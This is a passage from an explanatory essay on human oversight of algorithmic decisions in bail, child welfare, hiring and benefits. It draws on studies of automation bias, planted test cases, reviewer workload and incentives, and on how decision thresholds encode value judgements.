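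The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges faced similar defendants. In the example of 100 defendants, suppose a second judge with a similar caseload released all 100, and 15 of them missed court or got arrested. The first judge's 20 detainees would then have included about 3 people who would have done so if released, no more than if the judge had detained 20 defendants at random. If the second judge's total had been 22, the detainees would have included about 10.

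No judge releases everyone, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each score to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of people as a given judge.

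They compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate because a judge can disagree with an algorithm for two reasons. She may be more or less willing to take risks, or she may disagree about which people are risky. Only the second tests her ability to predict. The distinction matters in the benefits office too, because a clerk can be good at choosing claims and still override too often. Suppose a clerk overrides 1,000 refusals at a score of 0.85, and 800 of those claims are invalid. If the office had set the software to pay 1,000 more claims, it would have chosen from the same group and 850 would have been invalid, so the clerk chose better than the software. But the office gains nothing from the overrides, because the 200 valid claims save 800 units and the 800 invalid ones cost 800.

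On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The study estimates that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The 69% estimate is uncertain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* and write that "most" judges' overrides were no better than random.

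The judges may even have jailed the safer defendants. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released went on to commit misconduct. If everyone had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have done so, which implies a rate of only about 9% among the people jailed. The estimate is too rough to rule out that the two groups were equally risky, but it provides no evidence that the judges detained the riskier defendants. Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of incidents, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

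These results depend heavily on the line. If the researchers ignore the random assignment and allow for every possible behaviour among the detained, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges cared more about serious crimes than missed hearings, and the share was 91%.

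### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it at least as often as their colleagues did, and had similar experience and politics. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

The better and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used everything else. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the algorithm's facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with clinical psychologists. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, so they were probably getting something useful from the rest of the file. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's psychologists generally had.

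The rest of the file included the defendant's address, details of the charges, and warnings from a pretrial officer, for example that the defendant might threaten a witness. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predicted more. Events outside the file also affected their decisions. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that after weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The better judges showed no such drop.

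When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The researchers call this evidence about causes suggestive, which is fair given that there were only 62 judges.

Differences in skill between judges persisted. A judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even with hundreds of cases each, for a court to reliably identify its best judges and let only them override. A benefits office would have the same trouble ranking its clerks unless it investigated a large sample of each clerk's overrides.

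### Spotting a wrong score

The bail study compares people with an algorithm that was working normally, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what people do when the score is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, but the system wrongly read some facts about families as zero. The county later worked out the correct scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the staff's decisions on 11,802 calls with both the scores they saw and the correct ones.

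Staff decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores shown on the screen. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the families they investigated in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the second.

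Staff were less good at correcting scores that were too high. If the risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of the families flagged in this way. The rate was lower for families flagged by mistake, as it should be, but it was still 57%. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

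The fault changed the score but not the underlying records, and staff could read those records and listen to the call. They had also learned the job before the score existed. They may not have noticed the error, because someone who only read the records would also have come closer to the correct score. But they didn't ignore the score altogether, since they investigated 58% of the calls that deserved the highest flag before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards.

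De-Arteaga and colleagues can't show that the staff were right about the children, because even the corrected score is only a prediction and the county learned little about families it never visited. The researchers also ask whether people who had never worked without the score would have done as well.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people who could override recommendations were slightly less accurate on average than people who could not. Their 292 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. They received recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources' recommendations were almost identical. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their answer. The other 184 could change it, and did so 63% of the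 time. Their answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the people who had no choice.

Participants were also slightly less likely to change the worst recommendations. They changed 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest, and their changes to the bad ones were smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail to act as an "emergency brake".

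That conclusion is too broad for this experiment. Participants saw the same nine facts about each teenager that the model used, such as their favourite subject and family background. If a teenager with an unpromising profile did brilliantly, the participant had no more evidence of it than the model did. Participants could second-guess a recommendation but had no way to check it. They also had no training in the task and no feedback, and the loss of accuracy was only 0.6 percentiles.

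For the benefits office, access to other records may be the most important difference between the two studies. When the faulty data feed lists a claimant as having moved abroad, a clerk who sees only that feed will probably agree with the refusal, but one who can look up last month's British payslip has a good chance of catching the mistake.

### Overrides that express a preference

People can also override a system because they prefer a certain kind of applicant. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre on whether human overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. In Germany and Italy, 528 people added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to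 predict who would perform well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" kind left both out.

Next, 1,411 professionals from recruitment and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

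The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally, but neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Yet this weak influence changed whom they favoured. Working alone, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men and Germans.

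The professionals had also said beforehand what kind of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices equally whether they used the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI, and the researchers conclude that people overrode the AI partly to follow their preferences. So the overrides didn't reliably remove the generic AI's bias, and they brought back some bias that the fair AI had left out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. It calls for continuous monitoring of the results and clear guidance on when to override.

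The experiment can't show what the participants would do at work, where discrimination is illegal and they would meet the applicants. They also had little basis for correcting the generic AI, since they saw the same facts it did. The generic AI was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' checks, at about 91% compared with 85%, so participants paid for results had a reason to follow it.

Kaya and Bogers (2026) found a more encouraging result in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, an analysis of 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. An AI recommended candidates for each job, and recruiters could look through the recommendations or skip them before searching the database themselves. Recruiters working alone produced lists that treated men and women more equally than the AI's did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the AI's recommendations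 first and then searched for more people.

One likely reason for the difference is that Jobindex hides each candidate's name, photo and gender, which makes it hard for recruiters to act on a preference for men or women. Recruiters could also add people to the list, whereas the Commission's participants could only choose between two candidates. But the recruiters decided when to use the AI, often based on how hard the job was to fill, so the comparison may partly reflect different kinds of jobs. A balanced list also doesn't show that the recruiters found better candidates.

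### Trials that randomise the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) also examined real decisions but, unlike these other studies, randomized whether people saw a score. In a large Colorado county, child protection teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen set of families. The trial covered 4,681 children.

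Grimon and Mills then counted the children's hospital visits anywhere in the state. Hospital records exist for a child whether or not a social worker has visited, so they avoid the problem that makes bail decisions hard to evaluate. Children whose families had a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm was also slightly lower, by 0.05 standard deviations, although chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 20.

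The teams investigated the same share of families with the score as without it, and they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. They made the same number of visits, but to children who needed them more. The score summarised a family's history with the agency, which workers would otherwise have had to look up and piece together. Notes from their meetings suggest that this let them focus more on things the score didn't cover, such as the new allegation and recent changes at home.

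This trial is the best evidence that people and software together can do better than people alone. It is weaker evidence that they do better than software alone, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a comparison group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score would have outperformed the algorithm alone, but that estimate depends on a model of what would have happened. The trial also can't show whether any particular override was right.

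A trial of 1,891 cases in an American court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first field experiment of its kind, found no such benefit. Decisions followed the advice of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of decisions made without it. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. A later analysis of bail decisions found that the tool's recommendations contained more errors than human decisions and were harsher than necessary with cash bail. Angelova and colleagues found the reverse, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that bail algorithms outperform judges.

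In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how closely experts follow a score whose exact value is partly arbitrary. They built two models to predict admission to a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate overall, but on a scale of 1 to 10 they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

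Showing reviewers the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But the margin of error includes effects of up to about 1.1 points, more than a quarter of the roughly 4% admission rate among the applicants the models disagreed about.

The officers also read recommendation letters, which neither model had, so they had good reason not to rely on the score. But the study can't show that their decisions were right, because selective admissions has no agreed correct answer. It also had no comparison group without scores. Officers who disregard arbitrary differences between scores might also disregard a useful warning.

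### When people and software together beat either alone

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Grimon and Mills think their trial fits this pattern, because their social workers had information that the algorithm lacked and knew what went into the score. The 106 experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mainly show how people worked with earlier systems.

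But a person who is worse than the system overall can still be better at certain cases, so average accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Suppose a clerk knows farm work well and gets only 5% of seasonal workers' claims wrong, but gets 30% of other claims wrong. Half of the office's 4,000 claims at 0.85 come from seasonal workers. The table shows the harm from errors on these 4,000 claims, not counting the clerk's time.

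| Who decides | Harm on seasonal claims | Harm on other claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 2,240 | 160 | 2,400 |
| Clerk decides everything | 184 | 636 | 820 |
| Clerk decides seasonal claims, software the rest | 184 | 160 | 344 |
| Software decides seasonal claims, clerk the rest | 2,240 | 636 | 2,876 |

The clerk and the software together can do better than either alone, or worse than either alone, depending on which claims she overrides. The best they can achieve is

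lowest harm = sum over kinds of case of min(harm if the person decides, harm if the software decides)

A clerk and software together can cause less harm than the better of the two working alone, but only if each is better at some kind of case. If the software is better at every kind, the clerk's overrides can only add harm. Learning to defer uses the same logic, except that the system chooses which cases the person decides. With overrides, the clerk chooses, so she has to know which cases she judges better than the software.

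People often don't know when their own insights are more valuable than an algorithm's output. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when they weren't. The weaker bail judges probably thought an out-of-state address was important information.

Schechtman and colleagues studied a trial in which Georgia State University randomly assigned 520 students to intensive advising, where software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help. After six years, these students' graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of students with ordinary advising. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the software didn't have, such as a student's money problems or career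 plans.

The researchers tested whether an intervention was still related to students' later outcomes after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. Expert judgement is only a plausible explanation for such a relationship, because other things could also produce it, and the researchers prove that data of this kind can't settle the matter. They also had no record of the software's actual predictions. Of the 11 universities in the wider trial, only Georgia State had a significant benefit, so having good advisers and a warning system doesn't guarantee a benefit.

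### Older scores and current AI

Most of this evidence comes from studies of simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in criminal justice use older statistical methods. The only tool they found in use that relied on more advanced machine learning was at Pennsylvania's parole board. The score in the Colorado trial came from a form of regression, and the score in the bail study came from adding up points.

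A more complex model wouldn't necessarily have changed the results, since the points system in the bail study predicted misconduct among released defendants about as well as a much more sophisticated model did. Current AI differs from the older tools more in what information it can use. It can read the fruit picker's contract and the letter about the sister's loan, which the older tools couldn't, and this removes part of the clerk's advantage, though she could still phone the farm. As the software gets better at using documents, overrides based on the same documents are more likely to do harm, and useful overrides will increasingly depend on facts the clerk has found out herself.

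Current AI can also explain its output in fluent prose, whereas the hotline staff saw only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought showing staff the facts behind the score might have helped them notice the fault. It might also have made them trust the summary and stop opening the records. A convincing paragraph arguing that a claimant has moved abroad could likewise help a clerk spot a mistake or discourage the clerk from checking, and we can't tell which is more likely from studies in which staff saw only scores.

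The evidence from newer systems doesn't settle whether human overrides correct mistakes. The study of the Danish recommender, which processes the text of CVs and job advertisements, measured gender balance. Utah's prescription pilot records how often doctors disagree with a current AI system, but the doctors' opinions are the standard for assessing the AI, so the pilot can't show who was right when they disagreed.

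Good overrides also fix few mistakes if they are rare. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that people who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia, agree with it 96.8% of the time. If the benefits office's clerks agreed with its 7,000 refusals that often, they would override 224 of them. Even if all of those overrides were right, 466 wrongful refusals would remain.

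## What makes reviewers examine a case instead of approving it

Some clerks approve the software's refusals without reading the files. A clerk may do this because her attention has drifted, she has no time, her managers discourage disagreement, or they reward her for something else. No single change to her job would deal with all four causes, though supporters of human review tend to blame badly designed jobs and think better ones would fix the problem.

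### Automation bias and accurate software

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch mistakes. In another experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, and they chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to follow. But other research in the same report suggests that explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have money at stake.

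People can also stop checking for a sensible reason, which is that the software is usually right. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a choice. Checking takes effort, so a person checks only when

chance that the system is wrong > cost of checking

where the cost is a fraction of what a right answer is worth to her. This has the same form as Chow's reject rule, except that the clerk applies it to her own effort. Suppose checking costs her 5% of the value of a right answer. She will check refusals scored 0.85, where the software is wrong 15% of the time, and approve those scored 0.97 unread. If developers improve the software until only 4% of the first group are wrong, she will stop checking those too, and nobody will catch the errors that remain.

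To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths for an interview. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their maths, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI whose accuracy they knew. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The estimates below cover the last 32 applicants, after a practice phase, and adjust for differences between recruiters.

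| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiters' decisions that were right | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per applicant | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each applicant than those with the 75% tool, and followed its advice more often. Recruiters with no AI spent about as long as the 85% group, so the weaker tool seems to have made people more careful than usual.

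The evidence is thin for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that an organisation may get better decisions by giving people worse AI. The two groups made about the same share of right decisions, and the difference approached statistical significance only on a 10-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. More importantly, following the 85% tool every time would have produced more right decisions than either group made. The benefits office shouldn't make its software worse to keep its clerks attentive, and needs another way to make checking worthwhile.

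### Planted cases

The office could plant files with known mistakes among the real ones. Adding 100 wrongful refusals to the 3,000 refusals scored 0.97 would raise the share of files with a mistake from 3% to about 6%. The clerk whose threshold for checking is 5% would then start checking, provided she couldn't tell which files were planted.

A similar problem occurs in visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

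Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets on students searching for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, with 32 students, the researchers added one planted image for every three real ones and told the students after each planted image that it had contained a target. With the planted images, the students found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without them, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

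The benefit was narrow, since students got no better at finding an O when every planted target was a T, and vice versa. Eye tracking showed that students didn't inspect more letters but looked first at those resembling the target planted more often, which may explain the result. A clerk who keeps meeting planted files about seasonal workers may therefore get better at spotting seasonal workers but not at spotting a faulty data feed.

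Earlier results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that other researchers tried several remedies for missed targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than a second reader at improving detection, but this doesn't show whether they are better than nothing.

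For years, airports have mixed planted cases into screeners' daily work. Their X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real passengers' bags, and the screener learns at once whether an item she flagged was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

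Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found visible flaws in 24% of the planted images they examined (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022).

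This is good evidence that planted cases can measure how well people check, but it can't show that planted cases make people check better, because the airport had no comparison group without them. Detection of planted images rose over the four years, but the screeners may simply have learned to recognise the images.

Planted files are easier to justify as a test of the clerks than as a way to keep them alert. At the rate in the students' experiment, the benefits office would add about 2,330 planted files to its 7,000 refusals, which would take 700 units of clerks' time. If the clerks' detection of wrongful refusals improved as much as the students' detection of letters, they would catch about 52 more wrongful refusals, worth 210 units. At the airport's rate of about 3%, the planted files would take only about 63 units, but detection might improve much less.

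### Judging first, second readers and rotation

The office could have a clerk record her own decision before she sees the software's, so that she can't copy it. The EDPS report says this can reduce automation bias and that some radiology departments encourage it, but gives no figure for how much it helps.

The office would also have to settle disagreements between the clerks and the software. If clerks who judged first got 10% of the 7,000 refusals wrong, there would be about 1,250 disagreements, and the software would be right in half of them. A clerk who then saw the score and changed her mind might only be giving in to automation bias later, so someone else should decide, as in an audit. Hiding all the software's output could also do harm, since the score seemed to help Colorado's child protection teams by summarising each family's history. The office could show clerks the records the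 software had gathered but withhold the score and the proposed decision.

If the first clerk catches 70% of the 690 wrongful refusals, the remaining 207 amount to 828 units of harm. Having someone else read all 7,000 files would add a burden of 2,100 units, so even a perfect second reader would be worthwhile only for a small group of especially serious cases. A real second reader may also miss the same mistakes as the first. Becker and colleagues report that two searchers missed fewer rare targets in some studies but not in others.

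Rotation and breaks are cheaper, but the evidence for them comes from work unlike reading a benefits file. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more items after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, then faster the longer they worked. The EU lets screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four earlier real-world studies of fading attention. In one, radar operators' performance fell after 30 to 45 minutes, while in another, 16 radar operators showed no decline.

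### Time and the length of the queue

Even an attentive clerk can't read payslips, a contract and a letter in two minutes. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which people under time pressure searched less of each image and were less accurate, but didn't rely more on the automated aid. Time pressure can therefore harm a review without increasing automation bias.

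Pressure on reviewers builds quickly as their team nears full capacity. In a standard queue, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The ratio is 4 when the team is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to work out how much reviewers should check as the wait grows. Their reviewers glance at each AI draft, estimate the chance that it contains an error, and examine it only if that chance is above

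review threshold = cost of a reviewer's time / (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

Time spent reviewing one case delays every case behind it, so a longer queue raises the threshold, which is the chance of error above which a reviewer examines a case instead of approving it. In one example, risky drafts become more common. These take longer to review and cause more work when errors slip through, and the average wait more than doubles. The threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers check a smaller range of drafts even though more drafts need checking. A draft with a 30% chance of error would have received about half an hour of review before the change, but now gets none.

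Bartolucci and Vivo chose these figures for illustration and have no field data on how reviewers behave. Their reviewers skip checks because that is the best response to the queue in front of them, not because they are careless or biased, so training them to be more vigilant wouldn't solve the problem.

A workload limit would help, but only if the office had another way to handle the extra cases. The benefits office proposes about 135 refusals a week, which take 22.5 hours to review at ten minutes each. A clerk with 25 hours for this work can read 150. If a crackdown doubled the refusals to 270, she would have to spend less than six minutes on each file. A limit of 150 would let her keep reading properly, but the backlog would grow by 120 files a week. After ten weeks it would be eight weeks' work, and claimants with valid claims would be waiting for their money.

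So the office also needs to slow the system down when the queue grows. An agency running a crackdown can choose how many cases its software flags each week, and a platform can do the same with non-urgent suspensions. A benefits office can't stop people from claiming, so it would have to borrow staff. Letting the software decide more cases alone, as in the model of Saketos and colleagues, would save reviewers time, but they would review fewer cases.

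### Authority to disagree

Poland's job centres let advisers override an algorithm's decisions but made it hard to do so. From 2014 to 2019, the algorithm used data such as age, education and work history to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that advisers changed the category in fewer than one case in a hundred.

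The EDPS report gives several reasons. Advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared questions from higher authorities. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. Because these causes occurred together, the case doesn't show which mattered most, but training alone would have done little for an adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

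Rules can also make one decision easier than the other. In Allegheny County, hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring family uninvestigated. A benefits office has the same imbalance if a clerk can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it. If both decisions required a short reason, agreeing would no longer save the clerk work. It would also help to tell clerks in writing that they may override the automated decision, and to have someone other than their line manager look into complaints about reprisals.

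### What managers reward

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produce debt notices. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS report, many processed them without a proper review because performance targets favoured the number issued over accuracy.

An American dispute is over a target based on an algorithm's output. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, managed rehabilitation after hospital stays for patients in Medicare Advantage plans, and used an algorithm to predict how long each patient would need. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers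 applied the target to an average, an employee who let one patient stay longer than predicted would have had to offset it with a shorter stay for another.

UnitedHealth replied that it used the tool as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to make coverage decisions. It said those decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued in a federal court in Minnesota. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the algorithm had determined anyone's care. The company's reply and STAT's report could both be partly right, because a prediction that is officially a guide can still determine the outcome if managers judge staff by how closely they match it.

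Better incentives can improve checking somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. The benefits office could score its clerks with the weights it already uses, adding 4 points for each wrongful refusal they correct and subtracting 1 for each invalid claim they wrongly pay. It would have to base these scores on audited or planted files, since it doesn't know the right answer for the others.

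### The EDPS checklist as a specification

The EDPS checklist of May 2026 covers most of these remedies, so an organisation could use it as a specification for the reviewer's job. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal from item to item:

| Checklist item | Evidence that it improves review |
|---|---|
| Planted anomalies | Laboratory gains for targets like the planted ones; airport data support their use as a measure |
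| A maximum workload per shift | Time pressure reduced accuracy in an experiment; queueing theory also predicts less checking |
| Rotation and cool-down periods | A few real-world studies of fading attention, with mixed results |
| Two independent reviewers for high-stakes decisions | Mixed results in visual search |
| Training that includes known failures | Some research found less automation bias |
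| Plain-language reasons for each output | Mixed, with harm in some experiments |
| Power to override, and to stop the system without reprisal | Cases such as Poland's, but no measured effect |
| Periodic tests without the system | No measured effect |

The checklist doesn't include having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's answer, although the EDPS's own report recommends considering it. One sensible item on the checklist, which organisations could easily overlook, is to reconsider the arrangements for human oversight whenever they update the system. If Dell'Acqua is right about effort, an update that makes the software more accurate may also make its reviewers less careful.

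An office that can't afford every measure should probably start with authority and incentives. The evidence for them is weaker than for planted cases, but they cost little, and a clerk who spots a mistake can't correct it if her manager won't let her. A workload limit should come next, because even a well-trained reviewer can't do a half-hour review in ten minutes.

### How to tell whether reviewers are checking

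Organisations often report how many outputs their reviewers override, because software can count overrides automatically. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS report treats this rate as a reason to ask whether officers exercise their own judgement, but acknowledges that they may be right to trust the system.

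Override rates are no better for comparing reviewers. Suppose three clerks each review 1,000 proposed refusals, of which 100 are wrongful:

| | Clerk A | Clerk B | Clerk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Wrongful refusals caught | 80 | 10 | 38 |
| Correct refusals wrongly changed | 20 | 90 | 2 |
| Harm avoided, before clerks' time | 300 | −50 | 150 |

Clerk B overrides at the same rate as clerk A, but picks the files at random and does more harm than good. Clerk C overrides much less often than B and gets much better results. A manager with a 10% override target would be satisfied with B and tell C to find more mistakes.

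The checklist lists error detection rate and override frequency as measures of oversight. The office also needs to measure the share of correct outputs that the clerk wrongly changes. Airports often lack this figure. Buser and colleagues could measure only how many planted items screeners found, because the records didn't separate false alarms from bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A screener who flagged every bag would have found every planted item. The benefits office should therefore plant correct refusals as well as wrongful ones.

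Measuring a clerk's detection rate also requires enough planted mistakes. A clerk who catches 16 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. At the airport, 93 to 189 planted images per screener, depending on the period, were enough for a rough comparison between screeners. For decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard, which would have required 159 to 324 images. An office with four clerks might need a year or more to collect that many results without taking too much time from real work.

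Time per case is quicker to collect. A clerk who approves a file in 20 seconds can't have read six payslips, but a file that stays open for half an hour doesn't prove she read anything. Click counts may be even less informative. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the number of clicks per applicant didn't differ significantly between the groups with the 75% and 85% tools, although the time they spent did. The most useful comparison may be between the time spent on easy and difficult files, because a clerk who spends the same 40 seconds on each probably isn't adjusting her effort.

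The office can also give the same files to two clerks, without either seeing the other's decision, and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most answers are the same. Two clerks who each approve 90% of refusals at random will agree 82% of the time. A common correction is

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the clerks agree on 91% of files, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, or halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low figure means a claimant's outcome depends heavily on which clerk opens the file. Clerks can have a high figure and still be wrong, since two people who trust the same faulty record of who has moved abroad will refuse the same valid claims.

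## Who should set the decision threshold, and who may change it

Two clerks can agree that a claim is 60% likely to be invalid and still disagree about paying it, because one of them is more concerned about wrongful refusals. By setting the threshold at 0.8, the benefits office decides how to resolve that disagreement in advance for all 100,000 claims. Whoever can change the threshold therefore has more influence over who gets money than any clerk with the power to override.

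### The value judgement in a threshold

Lowering the office's threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 raises wrongful refusals from 690 to 4,690 and cuts wrongful payments from 8,400 to 4,400, so the total number of errors stays the same. Anyone choosing between the two thresholds has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

The threshold formula also works backwards. A threshold t is right only if

harm of a wrongful refusal / harm of a wrongful payment = t / (1 − t)

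so 0.4 is right only if a wrongful refusal is about two-thirds as bad as a wrongful payment.

| Threshold | Implied harm of a wrongful refusal, if a wrongful payment counts as 1 | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 16,690 | 1,400 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 4,690 | 4,400 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 690 | 8,400 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 11,800 |

An organisation that sets a threshold also chooses how much weight to give each kind of error, even if it has never discussed the ratio. A manager who picks 0.5 because it sounds neutral has in effect judged that leaving a household without money it is owed is no worse than paying a claim in error.

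People don't need to agree on the exact ratio, though. Since the office's claims have only five different scores, any ratio between 1 and about 5.7 leads to the same decisions as 4. A finance director who would choose 2 and a claimants' group that would choose 5 would therefore decide every claim the same way. Real scores take more values, but the two sides would still disagree only about claims that score between their two thresholds, here 0.67 and 0.83.

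### How a recommendation steers the person who decides

The threshold matters even when a clerk makes the final decision, because it determines which label the clerk sees, such as "refuse" or "high risk".

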